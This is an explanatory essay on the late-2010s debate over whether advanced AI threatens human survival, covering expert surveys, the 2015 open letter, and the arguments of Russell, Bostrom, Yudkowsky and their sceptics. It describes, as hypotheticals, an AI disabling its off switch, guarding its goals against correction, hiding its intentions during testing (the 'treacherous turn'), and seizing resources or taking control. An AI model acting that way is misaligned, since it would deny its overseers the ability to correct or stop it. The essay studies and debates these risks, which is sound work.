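# Does advanced AI threaten human survival? Expert surveys and the public split of the late 2010s

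## The question, its terms and how it became public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that machines more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's control over its future. A small number of philosophers and computer scientists had discussed it for decades before the discussion became public in 2014 and 2015. By the end of the decade, AI researchers, company heads, philosophers and politicians were publicly disagreeing about it. Some thought it was among the most serious problems of the century, while others dismissed it as a distraction or science fiction. During the same years, researchers began surveying the wider field to find out how common each view was.

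### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. There is no agreed test for it. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) linked the term, as used in the early 2010s, to a small minority who wanted to pursue general AI directly while most of the field worked on narrower problems. By 2018 the term had become an ordinary synonym for human-level AI.

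Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013. They avoided existing terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these would have tied their questions to particular groups. By their definition, HLMI can do the work of most human professions no worse than a "typical human" would. One expert reported being unable to say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified what "most" covered.

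The larger surveys that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016 kept the term but defined it more strictly. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used the same definition, with instructions to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Machines could meet the 2012 definition many years before they meet the later one, so dates for "HLMI" from different surveys may not refer to the same thing.

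Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain. Müller and Bostrom used a lower standard in their questionnaire, asking about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, used a stricter standard than theirs in a 2016 poll. His definition, reproduced in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), was "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. One proposed route to such a machine is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version improves it further.

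An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's future, such as people surviving but losing all say over what happens next. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that killed millions would not qualify if civilisation recovered.

The last term, "instrumental goal", means something worth pursuing because it helps with almost any other aim. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) listed the usual candidates for an AI system: avoiding being turned off, acquiring computing power, making copies of itself and getting money.

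The core worry is that people will give a very capable system a goal that, as written, is not quite the one they meant. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its bin onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Someone can notice that mistake and fix it. But a system able to out-plan its operators would have a reason to prevent the fix, since it could not finish its task if it were switched off or rewritten, and the harm could then be irreversible. It would also have a reason to take resources that people need. It could do all this without hating anyone or being conscious.

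### Possible, near, dangerous

Speakers on every side conflated three claims: that AI of this kind is possible, that it is near, and that it would be dangerous. If it is near, it must be possible, but the claims are otherwise independent, and people in 2014 and 2015 held them in nearly every combination.

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a joint article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, made the plainest argument that machines could outperform the human brain. They wrote that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than those in a human brain. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (the neural-network method behind most recent AI), was less sure that this would lead to superintelligence. He suggested that rising complexity might stall AI at about human level, with faster access to facts but nothing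 like superintelligence. The technology-policy researcher Miles Brundage quoted his remarks in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's work.

Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot, expected full AI within a few decades and thought it would probably do good. Luke Muehlhauser was more worried. He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to start at once because they thought making such systems safe could take several decades.

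Brundage complained that op-ed writers kept "debunking" the worry by listing what current AI could not do. Such a list is a fair reply to anyone who thinks advanced AI is close, but it does not answer Muehlhauser, whose argument does not depend on its being close. Likewise, fast progress is evidence that advanced AI may be near, but it does not by itself show whether the result will be dangerous.

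### Out of the specialist circles

Before 2014, people curious about the risk could read conference papers, edited academic volumes and a few books by journalists. The main American AI society had convened a panel in 2008–09 that considered the intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall, but still recommended more research. In their *Independent* article, which used the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* as its hook, Hawking and three co-authors named four nonprofit institutes doing serious work on the problem and thought there was little elsewhere. They compared this lack of preparation to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few decades and promising only to leave the lights on.

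Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. According to Brundage's summary, the book describes how superintelligence might arrive, argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic, and examines ways to avoid that outcome, concluding that most of the intuitive ones are surprisingly unsafe. Bostrom gave human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but allowed that it might come much sooner or much later. Brundage thought the book thoroughly refuted the assumption that the subject could wait, but did not think it settled whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

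On 3 August 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended a new philosophy book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book's American edition was still four weeks away, according to East Idaho News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014). Four years later, The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described the book's effect on the AI discussion as "outsized" and added that some would call it fear-mongering.

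More warnings followed quickly. On 24 October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Musk guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In the same answer, Live Science reported in *Elon Musk* (2014), he made a fairly sober request for regulatory oversight, national and perhaps international. He also said "we are summoning the demon", and this was the remark that spread. Kedmey (2014) quoted it in the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

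On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself at an increasing rate and slow biological evolution could not keep up. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014) reports that he was answering a question about the new software he used to speak.

The following month, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bill Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many human jobs first, which he thought would be good if managed well, and superintelligence to become a concern some decades later. The BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat* (2015) also quoted Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, who had said of losing control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

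### The letter of January 2015

Horvitz also signed the open letter that did most to present concern about AI as something respectable researchers shared. The letter came out of a closed conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, organised the conference and invited no press. The letter followed on 11 January with over 70 initial signers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). More than 11,000 people eventually signed.

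The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. It describes steady progress in AI, calls the potential benefits huge, and recommends more research on making systems "robust and beneficial". Its firmest line is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions danger only as "potential pitfalls" and never uses the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". Its signers did not ask anyone to slow down or stop. The institute did so in September 2025, when it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

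The attached research agenda, which Russell and colleagues later published, goes further. It opens with jobs, the legal liability of self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and software verification, and discusses loss of control in a second, long-term part. There the three authors explain why a system pursuing a task might resist shutdown and gather resources, and they quote the 2008–09 panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. They do not claim that human-level AI is likely soon. They argue that a non-negligible chance of achieving it is enough to justify a modest research budget, just as a homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen.

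The request was moderate enough that people who agreed on little else signed it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known figures in deep learning, as well as Etzioni, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking. The list does not prove that leading researchers feared extinction in 2015, since Horvitz signed too.

Within a day, many reporters had read too much into the letter. CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) mentioned a "sociopathic supercomputer" in its first sentence. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) included a picture of the Terminator. The BBC's report was calmer than its headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* (2015), but its most alarming passages came from an interview Hawking had given the month before, not from the letter. Some coverage was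 accurate. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) covered weapons and driverless cars as well as the loss of control.

Popular Science responded to the headlines with *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which accused journalists of lying to their readers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the institute's letter, told the magazine that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria, and that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused on superintelligence.

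Still, the reporters had a basis for raising the subject. The institute's conference programme, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" as one of its three-hour sessions, with Bostrom, Selman and Musk among the speakers. Days after the letter, Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of scenarios from which civilisation never recovers. Popular Science then added a note conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The letter was milder than both the press coverage of it and the views of some of its organisers.

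### Ford's interviews, and what a statement is worth

By 2018 there were many quotations, but many came from people who did not work on AI. The writer Martin Ford interviewed people who did. His *Architects of Intelligence* (November 2018) contains 23 interviews held between February and August, nearly all at least an hour long. The interviewees include Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Etzioni, Demis Hassabis of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Ford asked everyone about the same broad topics (jobs, the path to human-level AI, the risks), and nearly everyone gave a view on whether a superintelligent machine might escape human control. The book is the best single record of what leading figures thought in this period, because one interviewer put the question to all of them within seven months and let them answer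 at length.

Ford called his selection of interviewees subjective. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States, and seven had present or past ties to Google or its parent company. Ford included Bostrom to give the control problem adequate and balanced coverage. He also introduced that problem as "much more futuristic and speculative" than hacking, bias or autonomous weapons. The interviewees could revise and expand their edited transcripts, so the book records their considered positions.

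Neither Ford's book nor any collection of press cuttings can show how many researchers held each view. Public statements come from people who choose to speak or whom reporters seek out, and reporters often return to the same people. Popular Science complained in 2015 that story after story repeated the same lines from Musk and Hawking because they were famous, quotable and quick to paste in. A busy researcher who put the risk at about five per cent was unlikely to make the news. Ten worried quotations alongside ten dismissive ones would look like an even split even if the field were divided ninety to ten.

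Surveys are an attempt to fix this. Müller and Bostrom began theirs to find out how opinion was distributed, and they put the same questions to everyone in four defined groups. But only 170 of the 549 people they invited replied, and people who answer a questionnaire about superintelligence may think differently from those who don't. Someone who enters 10 per cent beside "existential catastrophe" also gives no reason for the number, so a reader who wants reasons has to go back to the people who chose to talk.

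## The case for taking the risk seriously early

Stuart Russell and Nick Bostrom came to the same argument from different directions. Bostrom is a philosopher who has written about superintelligence since the mid-1990s. Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, whose first edition already had a section called "What if we do succeed?" Between 2014 and 2019 they put the case for early work on AI risk to the public and to their colleagues. It has five premises, three about engineering and two about reasoning:

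1. Machines may come to exceed human ability (engineering).
2. A system's ability does not determine its goals (reasoning).
3. Nobody yet knows how to tell a machine, completely and correctly, what people want (engineering).
4. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown (reasoning).
5. People may be unable to reverse a mistake (engineering).

Bostrom's conclusion in *Superintelligence* is weaker than the headlines of the time suggested. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reconstruction of the book's argument, summarizes it as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of one. Bostrom did not claim to prove that disaster would happen.

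### Machines that exceed human ability

In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell illustrated what AI still lacked with DQN, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. It failed at games that need long plans. A person who sees a locked door thinks "I need to unlock that" and goes to find the key, but DQN had no such concept and worked only with single moves of the controls. Russell counted "two or three problems like that" and saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI once researchers had solved them.

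His list was much the same when Ford interviewed him for *Architects of Intelligence* three years later. A machine would have to understand language well enough to read a chemistry textbook and then solve exam problems for the right reasons. It would also have to plan over long periods. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, looked 20 or 30 moves ahead. Typing one paragraph takes tens of millions of muscle commands, so a robot that looked 30 commands ahead would be planning only a few milliseconds ahead. Bostrom's list also included better planning, along with better learning from unlabelled data and some grasp of cause and effect.

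Russell told Ford that these breakthroughs had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". He was largely wrong about language, where much of the later progress came from both. But he erred by expecting too little of existing methods, which strengthens the premise.

The risk depends on how well machines make decisions in the real world, and they would not have to beat people at everything to pose it. Russell expected the first general systems to be "very spiky", far above people at some things and hopeless at others. He pointed out that apes probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet their future depends entirely on what humans decide. Bostrom makes the same comparison with gorillas in *Superintelligence*.

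### Ability and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily drop a goal because it was stupid or cruel. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A highly skilled agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach.

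Russell gives the everyday example of a self-driving car that accepts any address as its destination. Making it a better driver will not cause it to start rejecting addresses divisible by 17.

Bostrom allowed that there may be moral truths, and that anyone who fully understands them may be moved to act on them. But a system might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and the argument only requires that an excellent planner can have strange aims.

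Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is hard to refute, partly because he defined intelligence so narrowly, but it establishes very little by itself. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals real systems will have. Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any goal one likes. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect developers to end up with well-behaved machines.

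Bostrom went further in one place, making the engineering claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. This was plausible when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand, but it is less obvious for systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing.

### Telling a machine what people want

In 2014 Russell gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble, which Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute republished. AI researchers usually give a system a "utility function", a formula that scores how good each outcome is, and the system looks for actions that raise the expected score. If the formula depends on only some of the variables the system controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values.

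For example, a car whose formula counts only arrival time gives zero weight to the passenger's comfort and the safety of pedestrians, so it would give up any amount of either to save one second. A strong optimiser will find the worst trade-offs, which a weak one might miss, so the outcome can get worse as the system gets better at its job. Russell wrote in a 2015 answer for Edge that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions".

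Bostrom's famous version is the paperclip factory, which he described to Ford as "a cartoon example". An AI runs the factory, and as it gets smarter, the factory does better and the owner is delighted. Eventually the AI is smart enough to see that it could make far more paperclips by taking control from people and using the rest of the planet as raw material. Paperclips stand in for almost any carelessly specified goal. Retellings tend to leave out the delighted owner, who has seen only good results and has no reason to stop.

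Russell's preferred example was a domestic robot that cooks the cat because the children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and nobody has told it that a cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. He used the story to show how much a machine must know about people before it is safe in a house, and that companies have a strong motive to get this right, since one such incident would destroy the domestic robot industry.

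The second use weakens the argument somewhat. If bad specifications cause embarrassing failures early on that do little harm, developers will fix them long before anyone builds a superintelligence. But the fixes may not hold. In 2015 Russell asked whether a system that behaves well would continue to do so as it became more capable, or would need ever more exact instructions, and he answered, "I don't know the answer yet."

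By 2019 Russell thought the failure had already happened on a small scale. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he wrote that social-media algorithms set to maximise clicks had learned to do so by manipulating users' preferences. He blamed what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective people have given it.

### The coffee robot

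Russell told Ford that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being shut down. He gave the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. If it is intelligent enough, it will work out that it can't fetch coffee while switched off, or as Russell put it, "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead". So it has a reason to disable its off switch, and possibly to "neutralize" anyone who might reach for it.

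The most common reassurance Stuart Russell heard from other AI researchers was that people could always switch the machine off. Alan Turing had raised the same possibility decades earlier without putting much faith in it. Russell compared this reassurance to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

The general claim is Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis", that many intelligent agents are likely to share the same instrumental goals even if their final goals differ. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* gives the example of the harmless-sounding goal of solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A superintelligent machine with that goal would still want the resources people live on, because it could use them to work on the problem.

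Bostrom thought protecting goals was in one sense more basic than survival. Software can copy itself, so the loss of one copy may not matter much. But if someone rewrites its goal, nothing is left that pursues the old one. Ford objected that people change their goals all the time and asked why a superintelligence wouldn't. Bostrom answered that it would judge any proposed change by its current goals, and by those the change would nearly always look bad. But he admitted that an agent might alter its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, and that a system of roughly human ability might scramble its goals by accident while trying to improve itself.

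This reasoning is sound but conditional. Bostrom wrote only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. A system may also have a reason to protect itself and not act on it. The coffee robot, for example, might calculate that nobody is likely to touch the switch in the next five minutes and that disabling it would only delay the coffee. The danger is real only if a system plans towards results in the world, knows that people can stop it, and can do something about that. DQN met none of these conditions. Russell noted that it could not tamper with its own score because it could only make moves inside the game. Whether companies would go on to build systems that do meet the conditions is a question about engineering and commerce, which we can't answer by reasoning about goals.

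### Mistakes that people cannot undo

Engineers usually learn by making mistakes and fixing them. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that this might fail with AI because of what he called the "treacherous turn". In his example, an AI whose task is to please its sponsor discovers that the most effective method is to turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". It does so if it is already too powerful to stop, and otherwise may hide the idea until it is. A system might therefore behave perfectly throughout testing because people could still correct it then, and the early failures that would alert everyone might never happen.

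This premise matters most, because without it the others describe expensive accidents rather than a threat to human survival. It is also the least secure. It requires a system to gain such a lead that people and their other machines cannot resist it, and Brundage, who otherwise admired the book, thought Bostrom had left that question open. Russell's real-world warning does not settle it either. He reminded Ford that in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms wiped out more than a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. That was too fast for anyone to intervene, but prices recovered most of the loss the same day.

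After describing the mismatch between AI and human goals and an AI's reasons for self-preservation, Muehlhauser wrote in his World Economic Forum article that these points alone do not establish a serious existential threat. The technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might deal with it as they dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He still wanted research to start at once because he expected the work to take several decades.

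### Why the date did not matter

None of the five premises contains a date. Bostrom wrote in his book that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close or that anyone could predict one precisely. Two years later, Oren Etzioni cited a poll in which most respondents put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and treated this as an answer to Bostrom. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied by quoting Bostrom's disclaimer in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in that poll and was still worried.

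He argued that when to start depends on how long until the problem arrives and how long a solution takes to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote in 2019, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to work on it, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. The analogy favors his side, because nobody can calculate the arrival of superintelligence the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's course, and engineers facing an asteroid would at least know what they were trying to deflect. Some safety work may be impossible to do well until the machines exist. The analogy does answer the narrower objection that a distant problem can always wait.

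The worry was also much older than the recent progress in AI. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set it out in the journal *Science* when the best learning machines played checkers. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them and so must always stay under their makers' control. The checkers programs already contradicted this belief, because after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen.

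Wiener's main concern was speed. People can criticise a machine's plan only once they understand it, and by then the machine may have carried it out. If we cannot intervene in time, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before anyone thinks to stop it. He also described a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country really wants, the machine could win on points in a war the country does not survive.

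Wiener's bottle factory closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip factory, which came more than fifty years later. Wiener's example doesn't require superintelligence, only a machine that acts faster than its owners can understand it. Some of his friends expected a master-level chess machine within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to offer a prediction of his own.

Russell repeatedly answered people who thought superintelligence would never come with a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remarks the next morning, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told Ford that about 16 hours passed between Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea.

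The story is a good reply to anyone who is certain that something cannot happen, since a leading expert was certain and was wrong within a day. It supports less than it may seem to, partly because experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that really were unworkable, and people don't retell those cases. Szilard also had only an idea in 1933. He did not demonstrate that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs until March 1939, and the first bomb came in 1945. Even in Russell's chosen case, about twelve years passed between the insight and the weapon, though very few people used that time to think about control.

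### Russell's remedy

Russell wanted AI researchers to build machines that help people achieve their objectives but are never certain what those objectives are. Such a machine would learn about them by watching what people do, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given a score and finds the behaviour that earns the most, while in the inverse method it observes behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be pursuing. A robot that sees its owner grind beans, heat milk and look happier every morning should conclude that its owner values coffee, without coming to want any itself.

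Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot does not know *U*, the true value to the human of the action it is about to take. If it acts without consulting the human, it expects the average value, E[*U*]. If it lets the human decide, and the human stops it exactly when *U* is negative, it expects E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and letting the human decide is worth 6. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the plan is worth +10, the figures are 9.8 and 9.9, and at full certainty the advantage of letting the human decide disappears. Russell meant this when he told Ford that the machine's uncertainty about the human objective is the margin of safety.

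The result depends on the human making good decisions. Russell's lecture slides state the assumption that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to a better outcome. But people sometimes press the wrong button. If the human wrongly stops one good plan in twenty, the robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good expects about 9.4 from leaving the decision to the human, less than the 9.8 it gets by ignoring the switch. So the robot has to stay quite unsure of its plans if it is to leave the decision to the human, and designers have to preserve that uncertainty while it learns more about what people want.

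Russell's proposed remedy changed over these years. In 2015 he said that "we will have to build in these value functions" if people were to trust domestic robots. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, an extract from his 2019 book, he called putting in values "exactly the mistake" to avoid, because getting them exactly right is so difficult. He favored machines that learn to predict what each person would prefer.

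He also acknowledged that he was far from the proofs he hoped for. He told Quanta Magazine that it would be fairly easy to prove that DQN could never change its goal, but much harder if the program had an arm and could reach round to alter the scoreboard. Proving this for a system that rewrites its own code is harder still. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and a similar barrier might block any general proof about a machine that can turn itself into any other.

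### Disagreements within the camp

Russell and Bostrom agreed more about the problem than about what to do. Russell put much of his trust in the AI profession and the market. He told Ford that civil engineers don't boast that their bridges stay up, because staying up is part of what "bridge" means, and he wanted control to become part of what "AI" means. He also expected customers to help by refusing to buy assistants that booked them into $20,000-a-night hotel rooms.

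Bostrom worried more about competition. In a close race, he said, the winner is whoever spends the least effort on safety. He wanted the leading developer to be able to stop for six months, or even a couple of years, to check its system before making it more powerful. One way to make such a pause possible was a believable promise to share the benefits, so that the losers of the race would gain too.

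In 2018, Bostrom did not want governments involved and saw no need yet for any regulation of superintelligence. It was unclear what governments could usefully do, and he feared that alarming talk might start an arms race. Musk, by contrast, had been asking for regulatory oversight since 2014. Russell thought in 2014 that regulating basic research would be infeasible and misguided, but he campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which he regarded as a separate and more immediate danger.

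Russell's and Bostrom's expectations differed more in tone than in substance. When pressed, Russell said he expected AGI within his children's lifetime. He called himself an optimist, though he thought researchers had made only a small start on the control problem. Even if they solved it, he worried that someone might build an unsafe system anyway, or that people might hand over so many decisions to safe systems that they lost the ability to run their own affairs. Bostrom told Ford he was "full of both hopes and fears". Progress had been faster than he expected. In his book, he had guessed that at the existing pace a machine would beat the best Go players in about a decade, but it took two years.

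Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was far more pessimistic than either. His best-known line is that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) applied this idea to a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The machine would turn all available resources into computers and remove humans, who might interfere or build a rival. MIRI held, with few of the qualifications in Bostrom's paper, that the same logic applies to almost any goal one can specify.

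Russell and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how hard it would be to give a machine the right goal. Russell told Edge that learning human values did not seem intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works, and that books and films hold a vast amount of evidence about them. Yudkowsky's side replied that a machine can know what people want without trying to provide it, as the orthogonality thesis would suggest. Yudkowsky also did not think a warning would come in time. In a 2017 essay he argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, no event after which everyone would agree that it was close and that worrying about it was respectable. He and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

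## The case that the fear is misplaced

Several people who publicly rejected this argument knew the technology as well as Russell did. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had developed the kind of neural network that made computer vision practical. Andrew Ng had co-founded Google's deep-learning project and then built up the AI group at Baidu, the Chinese search company. Rodney Brooks had run MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker worked outside AI but had been arguing about neural networks since the late 1980s.

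The sceptics had no common position. A few doubted that superhuman AI was possible, and more thought it was too distant to work on. Their strongest arguments were that it would not be dangerous even if it came.

### Whether superhuman AI is possible

In September 2016, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The report's 17-member panel, made up mostly of AI researchers, wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

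Russell answered in 2019 that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible before the panel did. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He said the panel had offered no evidence, and he could not see what evidence would show that no arrangement of atoms can outperform a brain. He suspected that the researchers were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

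That refutes the claim, but the panel may not have made it. Someone can dismiss a "race of superhuman robots" as a film plot and still expect human-level AI. The remark was also an aside in a report about life in a typical North American city up to 2030. The panel was more careful in its summary. It had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and it thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely to appear soon. Both claims concern only the near future. Two of the panel's members, Brooks and Oren Etzioni, told Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* two years later that AGI was achievable. Etzioni reasoned that the brain contains nothing but atoms, so thought is a form of computation, and people will probably work out how to do it in a machine.

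Pinker doubted the idea of superintelligence, though he had no objection to thinking machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he counted the idea that reasoning is calculation among the great ideas of history. But he did not believe in a single quantity called intelligence, of which a squirrel has a little, a person has more and a machine could have more still. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation, he complained that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same.

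Russell replied that his argument doesn't need a single scale. He started from Go, where machines already make better decisions than people, and listed what makes the game easier than life. A Go player sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred legal moves a couple of hundred times. A person sees only a fraction of the world, has to learn its rules, and makes plans that involve trillions of muscle movements. Researchers are trying to remove these restrictions. If they remove them all without making the decisions worse, they will have a machine that can plan better than a general or a chief executive. Russell called this conceivable but did not go as far as calling it plausible.

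Pinker also argued that a machine can learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow, and that people react in chaotic ways no program can predict. Just as this complexity stops us from foreseeing everything a superintelligence might do, it would stop a superintelligence from foreseeing everything we might do. Russell agreed that some fears in his own camp made no physical sense, such as a machine that knows what a person will say at a particular millisecond a hundred years ahead. But he thought a machine could outwit people with much less foresight. He cited the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggested viewing the fossil-fuel industry as a profit-maximising machine that has already outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker thought a simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage.

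The limits Pinker describes are real, and they are a reason to doubt the godlike machines in some of the stories. But they don't establish how capable a machine could become, and a machine would only have to plan better than its opponents, who face the same limits.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The sceptics' best-known line came from Ng, who told a reporter in February 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). He said that in a few hundred years people may have settled Mars and be dying of pollution there, but nobody can do anything productive about that now. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), and with Ford in 2018.

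His evidence that the problem was distant came from machine translation. English–Chinese systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, a question-and-answer post reprinted by HuffPost, Ng added that almost all the economic value of deep learning still came from systems that need people to label their data. He wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough beyond this, but nobody could predict when it would come. That unpredictability is hard to reconcile with his guess that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

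Ng denied that the danger was near, but he allowed that AI might one day "turn evil". He seems to have pictured this as a machine becoming conscious, and he said most of his colleagues did not think they were on the way to building one. The argument about badly chosen goals doesn't require consciousness, so this part of his answer doesn't address it.

Russell repeated that preparation might take a long time. He also said the analogy was false, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggested comparing AI development instead to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

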